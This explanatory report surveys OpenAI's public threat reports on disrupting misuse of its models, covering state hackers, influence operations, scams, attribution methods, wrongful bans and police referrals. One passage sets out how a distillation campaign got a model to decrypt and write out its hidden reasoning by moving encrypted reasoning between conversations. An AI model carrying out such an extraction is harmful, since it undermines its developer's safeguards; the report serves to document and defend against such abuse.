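# OpenAI's threat reports on disrupting malicious uses of its models

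## What the reports are and how they began

In its public threat reports, OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, describes how people have misused its AI models and the accounts it closed in response. It issued the first report in February 2024 and had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The cases include hackers who work for governments, scam centres in Southeast Asia, people with apparent ties to the Chinese government who drafted surveillance plans, and covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them.

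In these reports, a threat actor is a person or group that uses, or tries to use, a service to harm others. Investigators usually look for a cluster, which is a set of accounts that they judge one actor runs or several actors run in coordination. OpenAI uses "disruption" to mean banning a cluster and, in some cases, sharing what it learned. Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot see the prompts, so they can check mainly the parts of a case that appeared elsewhere, such as a post on X, a website or a phishing email.

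### Usage policies and country limits

OpenAI bans accounts for breaking its usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. Under *Usage policies* (2025), the version in force from 29 October 2025, anyone who breaks or circumvents the rules may lose access or face other penalties. Because the rules are OpenAI's own terms, it can ban an account without a court order or proof of a crime.

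The rules also prohibit some conduct that is legal in many countries, such as political campaigning, which OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lists alongside lobbying and election interference. The company has relied on its rules about deception to act against influence operations. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) said these rules prohibited content falsely attributed to invented authors or organisations, impersonation without consent, and automated systems that pass as real people.

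OpenAI also limits access by country. It publishes a list of countries where it supports its API, the interface developers use to build its models into their own software, and treats every place not on the list as unsupported. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, anyone who uses ChatGPT or the API from an unsupported country, or offers them to others there, may be blocked or suspended. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) named China, North Korea, Iran and Russia among the unsupported countries, and reported that OpenAI would start blocking API traffic more strictly on 9 July 2024.

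Users easily get around these limits. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and the Russian operators in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) all reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which route a user's traffic through another location. The country rule still gives OpenAI grounds to suspend an account, regardless of what its owner typed.

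### February 2024: five hacking groups

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) appeared on 14 February, the same day as a longer post by its partner Microsoft. Microsoft's threat intelligence unit was already tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 nation-state actors, along with the digital identities and servers they used. From that infrastructure it collected signs that some of the actors were using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It passed these observations to OpenAI, which used them to look for abuse on its own platform and closed the accounts of five groups. Because the search started from actors Microsoft was already tracking, the companies did not have to infer from prompts alone that a user worked for a government.

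All five groups were state-affiliated, meaning that evidence linked them to a government, though their members were not necessarily its employees. Microsoft names such groups after weather, and the second word of each name indicates the country. Three of the five asked for text likely meant for phishing or spear-phishing. Phishing is sending deceptive messages to gain information or access, and spear-phishing tailors those messages to a particular target. The table combines OpenAI's and Microsoft's accounts.

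| Group and some of its other names | State link, according to Microsoft | What it asked the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (APT28, Fancy Bear) | Russia: military intelligence, GRU Unit 26165 | Information on satellite communication protocols and radar imaging; help with basic scripts, such as ones for handling files |
| Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima) | North Korea | Names of think tanks and experts on defence and North Korea; explanations of publicly known software flaws; basic scripts; drafts likely for spear-phishing |
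| Crimson Sandstorm (Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten) | Iran: assessed connection to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps | Phishing emails, including one to lure prominent feminists to a fake website; code for apps and web scraping; ways to disable antivirus software and escape detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon (Aquatic Panda, RedHotel) | China: state-affiliated | Research on companies, security tools and software flaws; debugging and scripts; text likely for phishing; commands of use after a break-in |
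| Salmon Typhoon (APT4, Maverick Panda) | China: state-affiliated | Translation of technical papers; public information on intelligence agencies and prominent people; fixes for coding errors; ways to hide processes on a computer |

Most of these requests would look ordinary coming from another user. The companies observed the requests but inferred their purpose from what they knew about each group. For instance, Microsoft thought Forest Blizzard's satellite questions might relate to military operations in Ukraine. In one case, the request itself showed the intent. Salmon Typhoon asked for help with potentially malicious code, and the model declined.

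The two posts agree, but they are not independent confirmation because they come from one joint investigation. Other security researchers also track threat actors that overlap with each of the five groups, using their own names for them. This supports Microsoft's account of who the groups are, but does not show what they did with ChatGPT.

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had yet seen "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques result from this use, and their research had found no significant attacks that used the models they monitored. Microsoft described the groups as treating AI as another productivity tool. OpenAI added that the activity was consistent with earlier tests with outside security experts, in which GPT-4, then its leading model, offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what other public tools already provided. That finding applies to early 2024. By August 2026,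 OpenAI's *Security* news page listed an item titled *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

Microsoft also announced four principles for its own AI services, covering state hackers, state-run manipulation campaigns and the criminal syndicates it tracks:

- On detecting such an actor on its services, it will disable the accounts, end the service or limit access.
- On detecting the actor's use of another company's AI, it will notify that company and share the data, so that the company can verify the finding and act under its own policies.
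- It will regularly exchange information with other stakeholders about threat actors' use of AI.
- It will inform the public about the actions it takes, "as appropriate".

The February case followed the principle on notification, with Microsoft supplying the lead and OpenAI making the decision to ban. OpenAI promised to monitor state-affiliated actors, exchange information with industry, apply lessons from misuse to its safety work and keep informing the public "when warranted". That last promise started the series of reports. OpenAI said at the outset that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse.

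### May 2024: five influence operations

The second report came out on 30 May 2024 and covered propaganda rather than hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) announced that the company had closed accounts behind five operations over three months: two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. The full report was OpenAI's first long one, at 39 pages, and Ben Nimmo was its named author. Influence operations leave more for outsiders to check than hacking does, because their output has to appear in public. OpenAI matched texts from its models to social media posts and published screenshots and the names of several websites.

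Bad Grammar was the only one of the five operations that nobody had reported before. OpenAI linked it to people from Russia and named it after its faulty English. The operators first used the models to debug code for posting automatically on Telegram. They then generated short replies in Russian and English to particular Telegram posts, and appear to have published them through at least a dozen accounts. The replies were about the war in Ukraine, politics in Moldova and the Baltic States, and American support for Ukraine. In English, the operators wrote as invented Americans from both political camps, and sometimes had two of these characters disagree under the same post.

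Doppelganger, the other Russian operation, was already familiar to researchers at EU DisinfoLab, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI banned four clusters whose methods differed enough to suggest separate teams:

- One wrote comments in five European languages for X and for 9GAG, a site where people share memes.
- Another translated Russian articles into English and French, many of them for a website that others had repeatedly tied to Doppelganger.
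- A third wrote and corrected French articles for another such site.
- The last turned articles from a German-language site into Facebook posts.

The commenting cluster connected to OpenAI through a service that helped people in Russia get around the country limits. The service was linked to companies in Russia and the Czech Republic, and OpenAI also cut off its API access.

The Chinese case concerned Spamouflage, which researchers first described in 2019. Meta had attributed it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the FBI had traced some of its social media activity to a unit of the Ministry of Public Security. Its operators generated text in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean for X, Medium and Blogspot. Articles from late 2023 attacked Japan for releasing wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant. In April 2024 a set of accounts on X posted a comment against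 the Chinese dissident Cai Xia and then replied to it themselves, using OpenAI's models to generate both the comment and the replies. The operators also used the models to debug code for a website that published personal information about Chinese critics abroad and called them traitors, though the models did not generate the site's content.

People in Iran associated with the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) used the models to write long articles in English and French that praised Iran and attacked Israel and the United States. They published the articles on IUVM's website, usually a day after generating them. They also generated headlines and website tags. One published set of tags still contained the model's reply to the operator, which suggested automation or careless proofreading.

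STOIC, a political campaign management firm in Israel, ran the fifth operation. OpenAI nicknamed it Zero Zeno, "Zeno" for the founder of Stoic philosophy and "Zero" for the near absence of an audience. The operation produced articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and four websites that posed as activist groups. Most of the material concerned the Gaza war and relations between Muslims and Jews, but some praised Israel's Histadrut trade union federation. In May the firm began to attack India's ruling party, the BJP, during the national election, and OpenAI disrupted some of this activity within 24 hours of its start. The models had also refused to supply personal information about people who commented publicly on the Histadrut.

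OpenAI saw several trends in the five cases. The operators used AI to write more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have managed alone, but all of them mixed AI output with older material such as manually written posts and copied memes. Some faked engagement by replying to their own posts. Many used the models for routine office work, such as changing double quotation marks to single ones in a list.

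OpenAI also described trends in defending against these operations. Its models' refusals hindered the operators somewhat, as when Doppelganger asked for cartoons of European politicians. OpenAI's AI tools shortened its investigations from weeks or months to days. The company also shared indicators, which are technical or behavioural traces that other firms can use to spot the same actor. The operators still made human errors. Bad Grammar posted the model's refusal messages as comments, and Doppelganger put a caption about Ukraine on a video about Gaza. OpenAI stressed that text still needs distribution to reach readers, and it rated none of the five operations above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

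### From compilations to single cases

OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published on 9 October 2024, covered hacking and influence operations together and reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and networks so far that year. The next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), dated 21 February 2025, had a wider scope and listed scams, spam and child exploitation among the abuses OpenAI wanted to prevent.

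That report contained the first scam case the company published, which OpenAI has since reissued as *Romance-baiting scam* (2025). People using the accounts, apparently in Cambodia, translated and wrote messages for a scam that combined romance with fake investments, and Meta found related activity on its own platform. Another case, in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), involved a Chinese actor who placed Spanish-language articles against the United States in mainstream Latin American news outlets.

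In 2025, OpenAI also began to frame the reports politically. Nimmo and colleagues presented the work as part of building "democratic AI", in support of efforts by the US and allied governments, and later reports have kept the phrase. OpenAI uses the reports both to record enforcement and to argue for its policy position, and this may influence which cases it includes.

OpenAI's June 2025 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described ten cases. They included deceptive employment schemes, a likely task scam (in which victims pay to unlock nonexistent earnings) from Cambodia, and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. In October 2025, OpenAI reported three hacking cases, several scam networks and two influence operations. It also described accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government entities, that asked for help with proposals for large systems to monitor social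 media. These accounts broke OpenAI's policies on national security uses. The company judged that they reflected individual rather than institutional use, so they do not show that a Chinese agency had adopted ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is the latest of the broad compilations. Its seven case studies cover two scams, a likely Chinese attempt to approach Americans under a consultancy's name, and four influence operations. The next report, from June 2026, is only 14 pages long and covers a single theme, Chinese-origin campaigns about American technology policy.

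During the summer OpenAI switched to publishing web pages on single cases. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 31 July, described a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance, gambling and impersonation schemes at once, and noted signs that some of the workers were victims of trafficking. On 25 August OpenAI described Russian accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert body whose website consisted largely of copied research. Fortune's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) called the institute an Israel-based think tank. OpenAI reported only that a few real people in Israel may have represented it, and that it could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia.

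On 30 September OpenAI posted an item on a coordinated "model-distillation" campaign. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI was now also using the word "disrupting" for action against a threat to its own product.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed on 8 October 2026 and covered two operations, which the company called Dark Clark (Russia) and Bogus Bylines (Iran). Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The Iranian operation used invented journalists. OpenAI appears to have published no further threat report by early December 2026.

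OpenAI has split some of its older compilations into separate pages, including *Scam operations* (2025) and *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). These pages are dated the first of the month, so the scam cases that OpenAI published on 7 October 2025 now appear under 1 October. The original reports are a more reliable source of dates for a timeline.

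## How OpenAI finds, attributes and bans malicious accounts

OpenAI's published cases follow roughly the same course. Investigators receive a lead, look for related accounts, search the internet for material they generated, and judge who is behind the accounts. OpenAI then bans the accounts, may pass on what it learned, and sometimes publishes the case. At most of these steps it has to choose how much evidence to require, balancing the risk of banning innocent users against the risk of letting threat actors keep their accounts.

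### The first lead

Some leads come from other companies. OpenAI received one from Microsoft in 2024, one from Meta about an operation in Africa, and one from WhatsApp, which Meta owns, about a scam network in Cambodia. These companies can see fake profiles on their own services, so OpenAI does not have to rely on prompts alone to suspect an account. But through these leads, OpenAI mainly finds actors its partners already watch. It may also repeat a partner's mistake unless it checks the lead against its own records.

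Other leads come from automated systems that flag accounts on OpenAI's own platform. The main choice is where to set the threshold for flagging an account. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a very low error rate affects many people. Wrongly flagging one in 100,000 of 500 million users would affect 5,000 people. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate's judiciary committee that the leading AI companies detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success". She added that they are improving, but have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

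OpenAI's investigators also use AI. In *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), they used AI translation tools to follow a scam that sent recruitment messages in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. OpenAI's case studies omit such tools' error rates and the threshold at which its systems flag an account. Publishing the thresholds would help threat actors stay below them, but without error rates, outsiders cannot judge how often the tools pick out the wrong person.

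### Linking accounts and finding their output

Once investigators have one suspicious account, they look for others connected to it. OpenAI's February 2026 report described an operation called Trolling Stone, whose users were probably in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay, Argentina and Kazakhstan. They all worked on the same unusual subject, the arrest in Argentina of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader. Their texts appeared on the same Facebook Pages and under the same articles. One Russian-speaking user also asked ChatGPT to translate instructions that seemed to be for a colleague of the user in Pakistan.

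Technical data can also link accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* mentions shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing among accounts that Anthropic tied to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Each of these signs can mislead because unrelated people may use the same VPN or buy access from the same reseller. Investigators can reduce the risk of banning bystanders by requiring several shared traits, but they may then miss part of the network.

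OpenAI then searches for the accounts' output in public. In Trolling Stone, a user edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, and it appeared online the next day under a journalist's name. The order matters because someone who pastes in an article after publication may only be a reader. Some operators tried to hide the match by removing the long dashes that people associate with AI writing. On one Ghanaian news site, this left a garbled sentence, which OpenAI could compare with the original.

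A match on a long article is much better evidence than a match on a short comment, which two people could write independently. Even an exact match only links an account to a text and does not prove that its user published the text, since a content farm may write for many customers.

### No Bell: an attribution to Russia

Attribution means judging who, or which country, is behind a cluster. OpenAI usually expresses its confidence with words such as "likely" and "very likely". In the case it called No Bell, it banned one ChatGPT account that "likely originated in Russia". The user wrote articles and social media posts about sub-Saharan Africa, most of which praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told the model that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

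After Meta supplied the lead, OpenAI found evidence in the user's prompts, which only OpenAI could see. The user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions, including edits and detailed feedback on articles, and attributed them to a manager. This suggests organised work under a Russian-speaking supervisor, although people speak Russian in many countries.

The second piece of evidence came from Facebook Pages that carried some of the user's content and posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. Facebook shows which countries certain Pages are managed from, and for a few of these Pages the list included Russia and Ukraine. The locations were public until Meta banned the Pages. They are weaker evidence than they seem because operators can buy Pages that other people set up. One Page, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5",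 and OpenAI thought the operation had acquired it from an unrelated supplier.

Many of the long articles carried the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly held a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research archive or the university's library, and an earlier online report had concluded that he did not exist. His supposed photograph matched one on the profile of a St Petersburg law student on a Russian networking site for lawyers. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but did not say how many of them the banned account had generated.

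The Godsin persona is the part of the case that outsiders can check most easily. It is good evidence of deception but weaker evidence of location, since anyone can copy a photograph from a Russian website. The attribution rests more on the manager's instructions, supported by the Page locations and the pro-Russian content. Together, this evidence makes it reasonable to call the operation's origin "likely" Russian. It does not identify an employer, and OpenAI did not name a government agency or company.

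### Silver Lining Playbook: an ambiguous case

OpenAI had less evidence in Silver Lining Playbook, another case in the February 2026 report. It banned a small set of accounts that it thought likely came from China. The users drafted English emails to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance, inviting them to give paid advice to a Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting.

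OpenAI used several signs to judge where the users were. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, were active mostly during mainland business hours, and connected through VPNs. They also used Simplified characters, which are standard on the mainland, whereas people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones. OpenAI therefore doubted the emails' claim that the operators were in Hong Kong.

None of these signs is strong alone. Hong Kong is in the same time zone as the mainland, so working hours cannot distinguish the two, and many people from the mainland live in Hong Kong. OpenAI does not support ChatGPT in China, so even a harmless user there probably needs a VPN. Together, the signs make mainland China a plausible origin, but they don't show whether the users worked for an intelligence service.

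OpenAI inferred the users' purpose from the content of their requests. They told the model to write emails that flattered each recipient's public-sector experience, offered bonuses while staying vague about the work, and quickly moved the conversation to WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams. They also asked where US federal offices were and which states had the most federal officials. One user wanted simple instructions for installing FaceFusion, a face-swapping program, and planned to use it on live video. OpenAI compared the emails with the methods foreign intelligence services are known to use to approach people.

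OpenAI acknowledged that some of the requests resembled ordinary recruitment or legitimate software installation. It described only "a possible intention for adversarial recruitment", and could not tell whether the users had sent the emails. A real consultancy might also write flattering messages, look up officials and propose a video call. The live face-swapping is harder to explain as ordinary business, and so is the location, if OpenAI was right that it was false.

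Banning the accounts requires less proof than attributing them to a firm. If the users were in mainland China, OpenAI could suspend them under its country restrictions, regardless of their intent. But OpenAI also published the firm's name and showed LinkedIn profiles affiliated with it, so a mistaken attribution could harm people who have never used ChatGPT.

### The ban and the action around it

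In the Cambodian scam case of July 2026, the evidence of the network's location included advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, a city that public reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. Besides banning the network, OpenAI passed indicators to other companies and to the authorities, and took steps, which it did not describe, to make it harder for the operators to return.

The signs of trafficking in this network included records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and conversations that mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. Some users discussed whether trafficked workers could face criminal charges. Giving the police information might therefore help free people, but it might also expose them to prosecution. OpenAI said it could not determine each person's circumstances.

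OpenAI took broader action in a case of model copying that it disclosed on 30 September 2026. The operators targeted its models' reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI hides this record from users partly because others could use it to train a rival model. Johnson (2026) explained in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, then asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they did not break its encryption or get into a database.

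The activity began at a low level in early July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern, from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when it said it had fully disrupted the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. It banned accounts, tightened its controls on sign-ups and infrastructure, expanded network monitoring and fixed the bug that let users move encrypted reasoning between conversations. The fix also stops new accounts from using the same method.

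OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson pointed out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution, and the company told him it was withholding further details "for security reasons". Anthropic also did not publish the underlying data when it attributed similar campaigns, but it said it had used IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

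The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that Moonshot did not respond. China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected similar US accusations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Companies do use distillation legitimately, with permission. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, warned that this makes it hard to stop abuse without discouraging legitimate work.

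OpenAI has since enforced its rules against copying on a much larger scale. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, dated 20 November 2026, described a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Drawing on that document, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, often removing whole networks at once. At that rate, staff can hardly study each account as closely as they studied No Bell, so whether the right accounts are banned depends heavily on how accurately the system links them.

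### Sharing and publishing a case

OpenAI shares its findings with partners only "where appropriate", according to a statement quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. In the model-copying case, it informed governments and other companies and said that competing models had the same weakness. If a company shares too little, an actor can continue on other services. But a wrong indicator can spread one company's mistake to several others, so recipients need to know how confident the sender is.

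When OpenAI publishes web addresses, bylines and screenshots, outsiders can check a case and look for related activity, but operators also learn which mistakes to avoid. OpenAI redacts some material, such as victims' details in scammers' records, and usually describes prompts instead of printing them in full.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

Users whose accounts are deactivated can appeal through the link in the ban email, or through a web form if they cannot open the email, according to OpenAI's help page on deactivated accounts. They can add context about how they used the service. OpenAI promises a reply "as promptly as possible", but the page gives no deadline or figures on how many appeals succeed. For some violations, OpenAI sends a warning first. Users can also appeal these warnings, according to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account*.

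OpenAI has admitted to some wrongful bans. In October 2026 it banned the security researcher @log4j for "Cyber Abuse", two days after he published an analysis of software on his own Samsung television. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reported that the ban also cut him off from about $500 in credit. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days, apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" it. An OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote that the company had never prohibited such analysis with Codex, its coding tool, and that the boundary was hard to draw. By then the case had attracted wide attention online, and most banned users cannot expect the same attention.

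In June 2026 a fault led OpenAI to deactivate an unknown number of accounts by mistake. Its support staff confirmed this on the company's forum, in the thread *Account Deactivated*, while replying to a user called rvarella. The user had received a ban email on 5 June and an automated rejection of their appeal. Staff first suggested a second appeal, then said the responsible team had reviewed the account and would not change its decision. They gave no reason and directed the user to a privacy portal to request a copy of their data. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fault affected this account or the user had broken a rule.

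Other complaints are similar, but nobody has verified them. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI had closed his account in March 2026 without naming a violation, rejected his appeal within a day and ruled out any further appeal.

Many more users reported sudden bans on 8 November. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) found that the reports came mostly from people who had resold access or shared accounts, but also from some who said they had done neither. The outlet found no statement from OpenAI, but suggested two possible reasons for the bans. OpenAI had recently limited how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card, and new usage policies, due on 20 November, would restrict the use of its models' output to train substitutes.

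Users cannot appeal a ban effectively if they do not know what they are accused of. If OpenAI banned a genuine recruiter because of a pattern like the one in Silver Lining Playbook, the recruiter could show a contract or a real vacancy, but only after learning that recruitment was the issue. A full explanation would help innocent users appeal, but it would also help real threat actors avoid detection next time. Naming the broad rule, as OpenAI did for @log4j, lets an innocent user respond to the accusation and reveals little about how detection works.

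### Reading conversations and telling the police

OpenAI's investigators read users' conversations. Its scam reports quote text that scammers pasted into ChatGPT and describe one user who asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Staff may review an account after an outside lead or an automated flag. In cases of possible violence, reviewers decide whether the user broke the rules and whether to inform the police.

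One such decision became a public controversy in Canada. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* quoted the company as saying it found the account through automated tools and human investigations into misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". Staff considered telling the police but decided against it, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reported.

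OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the company had not informed the police earlier because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which it then required. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public.

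OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

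OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for the failure to alert police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

The objection to wider reporting is that it exposes private conversations to surveillance by a company and then by the state. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* said the case raised this conflict between privacy and public safety. A person may describe violent thoughts to ChatGPT while writing fiction, or while angry or ill, without intending to act on them.

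OpenAI used a similar argument to defend its higher threshold. SeekYourSounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned* reported OpenAI's view that excessive enforcement can itself cause distress, for example when police arrive at a user's home. In her letter, O'Leary said the company tries to protect the privacy of the vast majority who use its tools responsibly while acting when public safety requires it. The looser criteria put more weight on safety and will probably bring more harmless users to the attention of the police. The public cannot assess the original decision because OpenAI has not published the conversations its reviewers read. No one knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later.

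## How the reports judge what an operation achieved

OpenAI ends most of its case studies by judging the operation's impact. It uses the six-point Breakout Scale for influence operations. It has no such scale for scams or hacking, and relies on other signs, such as what scammers wrote about their own earnings. An operation may succeed with little help from AI, so the reader also has to ask what the model contributed.

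### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo proposed the scale in 2020 in *The Breakout Scale*, published by Brookings. Researchers who expose influence operations rarely know what the operators wanted to achieve, so Nimmo based the categories on where the material appeared and who repeated it, which anyone can observe.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
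| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media: mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

Nimmo has since moved to OpenAI, where he was Principal Investigator on the Intelligence and Investigations team by October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025). OpenAI therefore rates its own cases on a scale that one of its investigators designed.

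The categories do not measure readership or whether anyone changed their mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but works poorly for those that do not need wide exposure. It cites an operation that ran fake social media personas for paying clients. Anthropic, which reported the operation in April 2025, wanted additional ways to assess operations that build relationships and join communities. The scale would also work poorly for the emails in Silver Lining Playbook, which could have succeeded with a single reply from the right official.

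### Ratings from 2024 to August 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI rated none of the five operations above 2 and concluded that its services had not significantly increased their audiences. In comments carried by LAist, Nimmo said that distribution was the operators' main challenge and that AI did not help them overcome it.

The ratings in OpenAI's February 2026 report were higher. OpenAI rated both No Bell and Trolling Stone, the campaign about the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev, at the low end of 4. Yet Trolling Stone had very little success on social media. Its Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions. Most of its comments appeared under articles the operation had generated itself. It also posted complaints about Rudnev's treatment under *Rolling Stone* Argentina's posts about music. OpenAI based the rating on a few articles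 that regional Argentinian news sites published, though it could not confirm how those sites had received or accepted them.

Fish Food received a lower rating, at the top end of 3, despite a far larger audience. OpenAI linked its accounts to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users wrote prompts in Russian and generated posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some posts appeared under the Rybar name, and others on accounts with no declared connection to it. One user also asked ChatGPT to edit or translate proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals, and no mainstream outlet that repeated the operation's content.

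Trolling Stone thus ranked above an operation with one tweet that got more than 150,000 views. On this scale, a single article on a small news site can lift an operation to category 4, while a huge following on social media alone cannot take it past category 3. News coverage counts for more because it can give a claim credibility and bring it to people who do not follow the operators. The category is therefore a poor guide to audience size.

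In August 2026 OpenAI placed the International Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category 3. The supposed institute promoted a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favourably. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the institute's website attributed to experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One was a study of migration credited to an Australian professor of food science. The operation's social media posts typically received few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

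The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts that promoted the website. OpenAI found that its models had not generated the site's articles or its reports on countries' sovereignty. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", which suggests machine translation from Russian or another Slavic language. OpenAI thought the institution mattered more than its current audience, since the operators could have expanded it over time. The Breakout Scale doesn't account for that possible growth because it measures only what has already happened.

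### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed Dark Clark, the first operation it rated 5. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Dark Clark became the widest-reaching operation through a hoax in Peru that drew a response from a politician.

The Russian operators reported to their superiors that they had posed as a regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Nationalists admire Bandera for leading a drive for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War, but others, particularly in Poland, revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested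 banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

Outsiders can therefore check the press coverage and the politician's reaction, but other parts of the story come only from the operators. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, noted that the operators' reports to their superiors are the source of the claim that schools sent back photographs. OpenAI did not take the operators' claims of success at face value, because they had also claimed responsibility for unrelated events.

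*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes further public evidence from Ecuador and Bolivia. In Ecuador, the operation spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. In Bolivia, during protests in May, it released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim, which suggests that officials thought it was spreading but does not show how many people believed it.

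The rating also involves some judgement. Category 6 includes "concrete action", and a school that held an event because of a forged email would arguably meet that description. But the Polish politician only proposed an entry ban, and no government is known to have adopted one in response.

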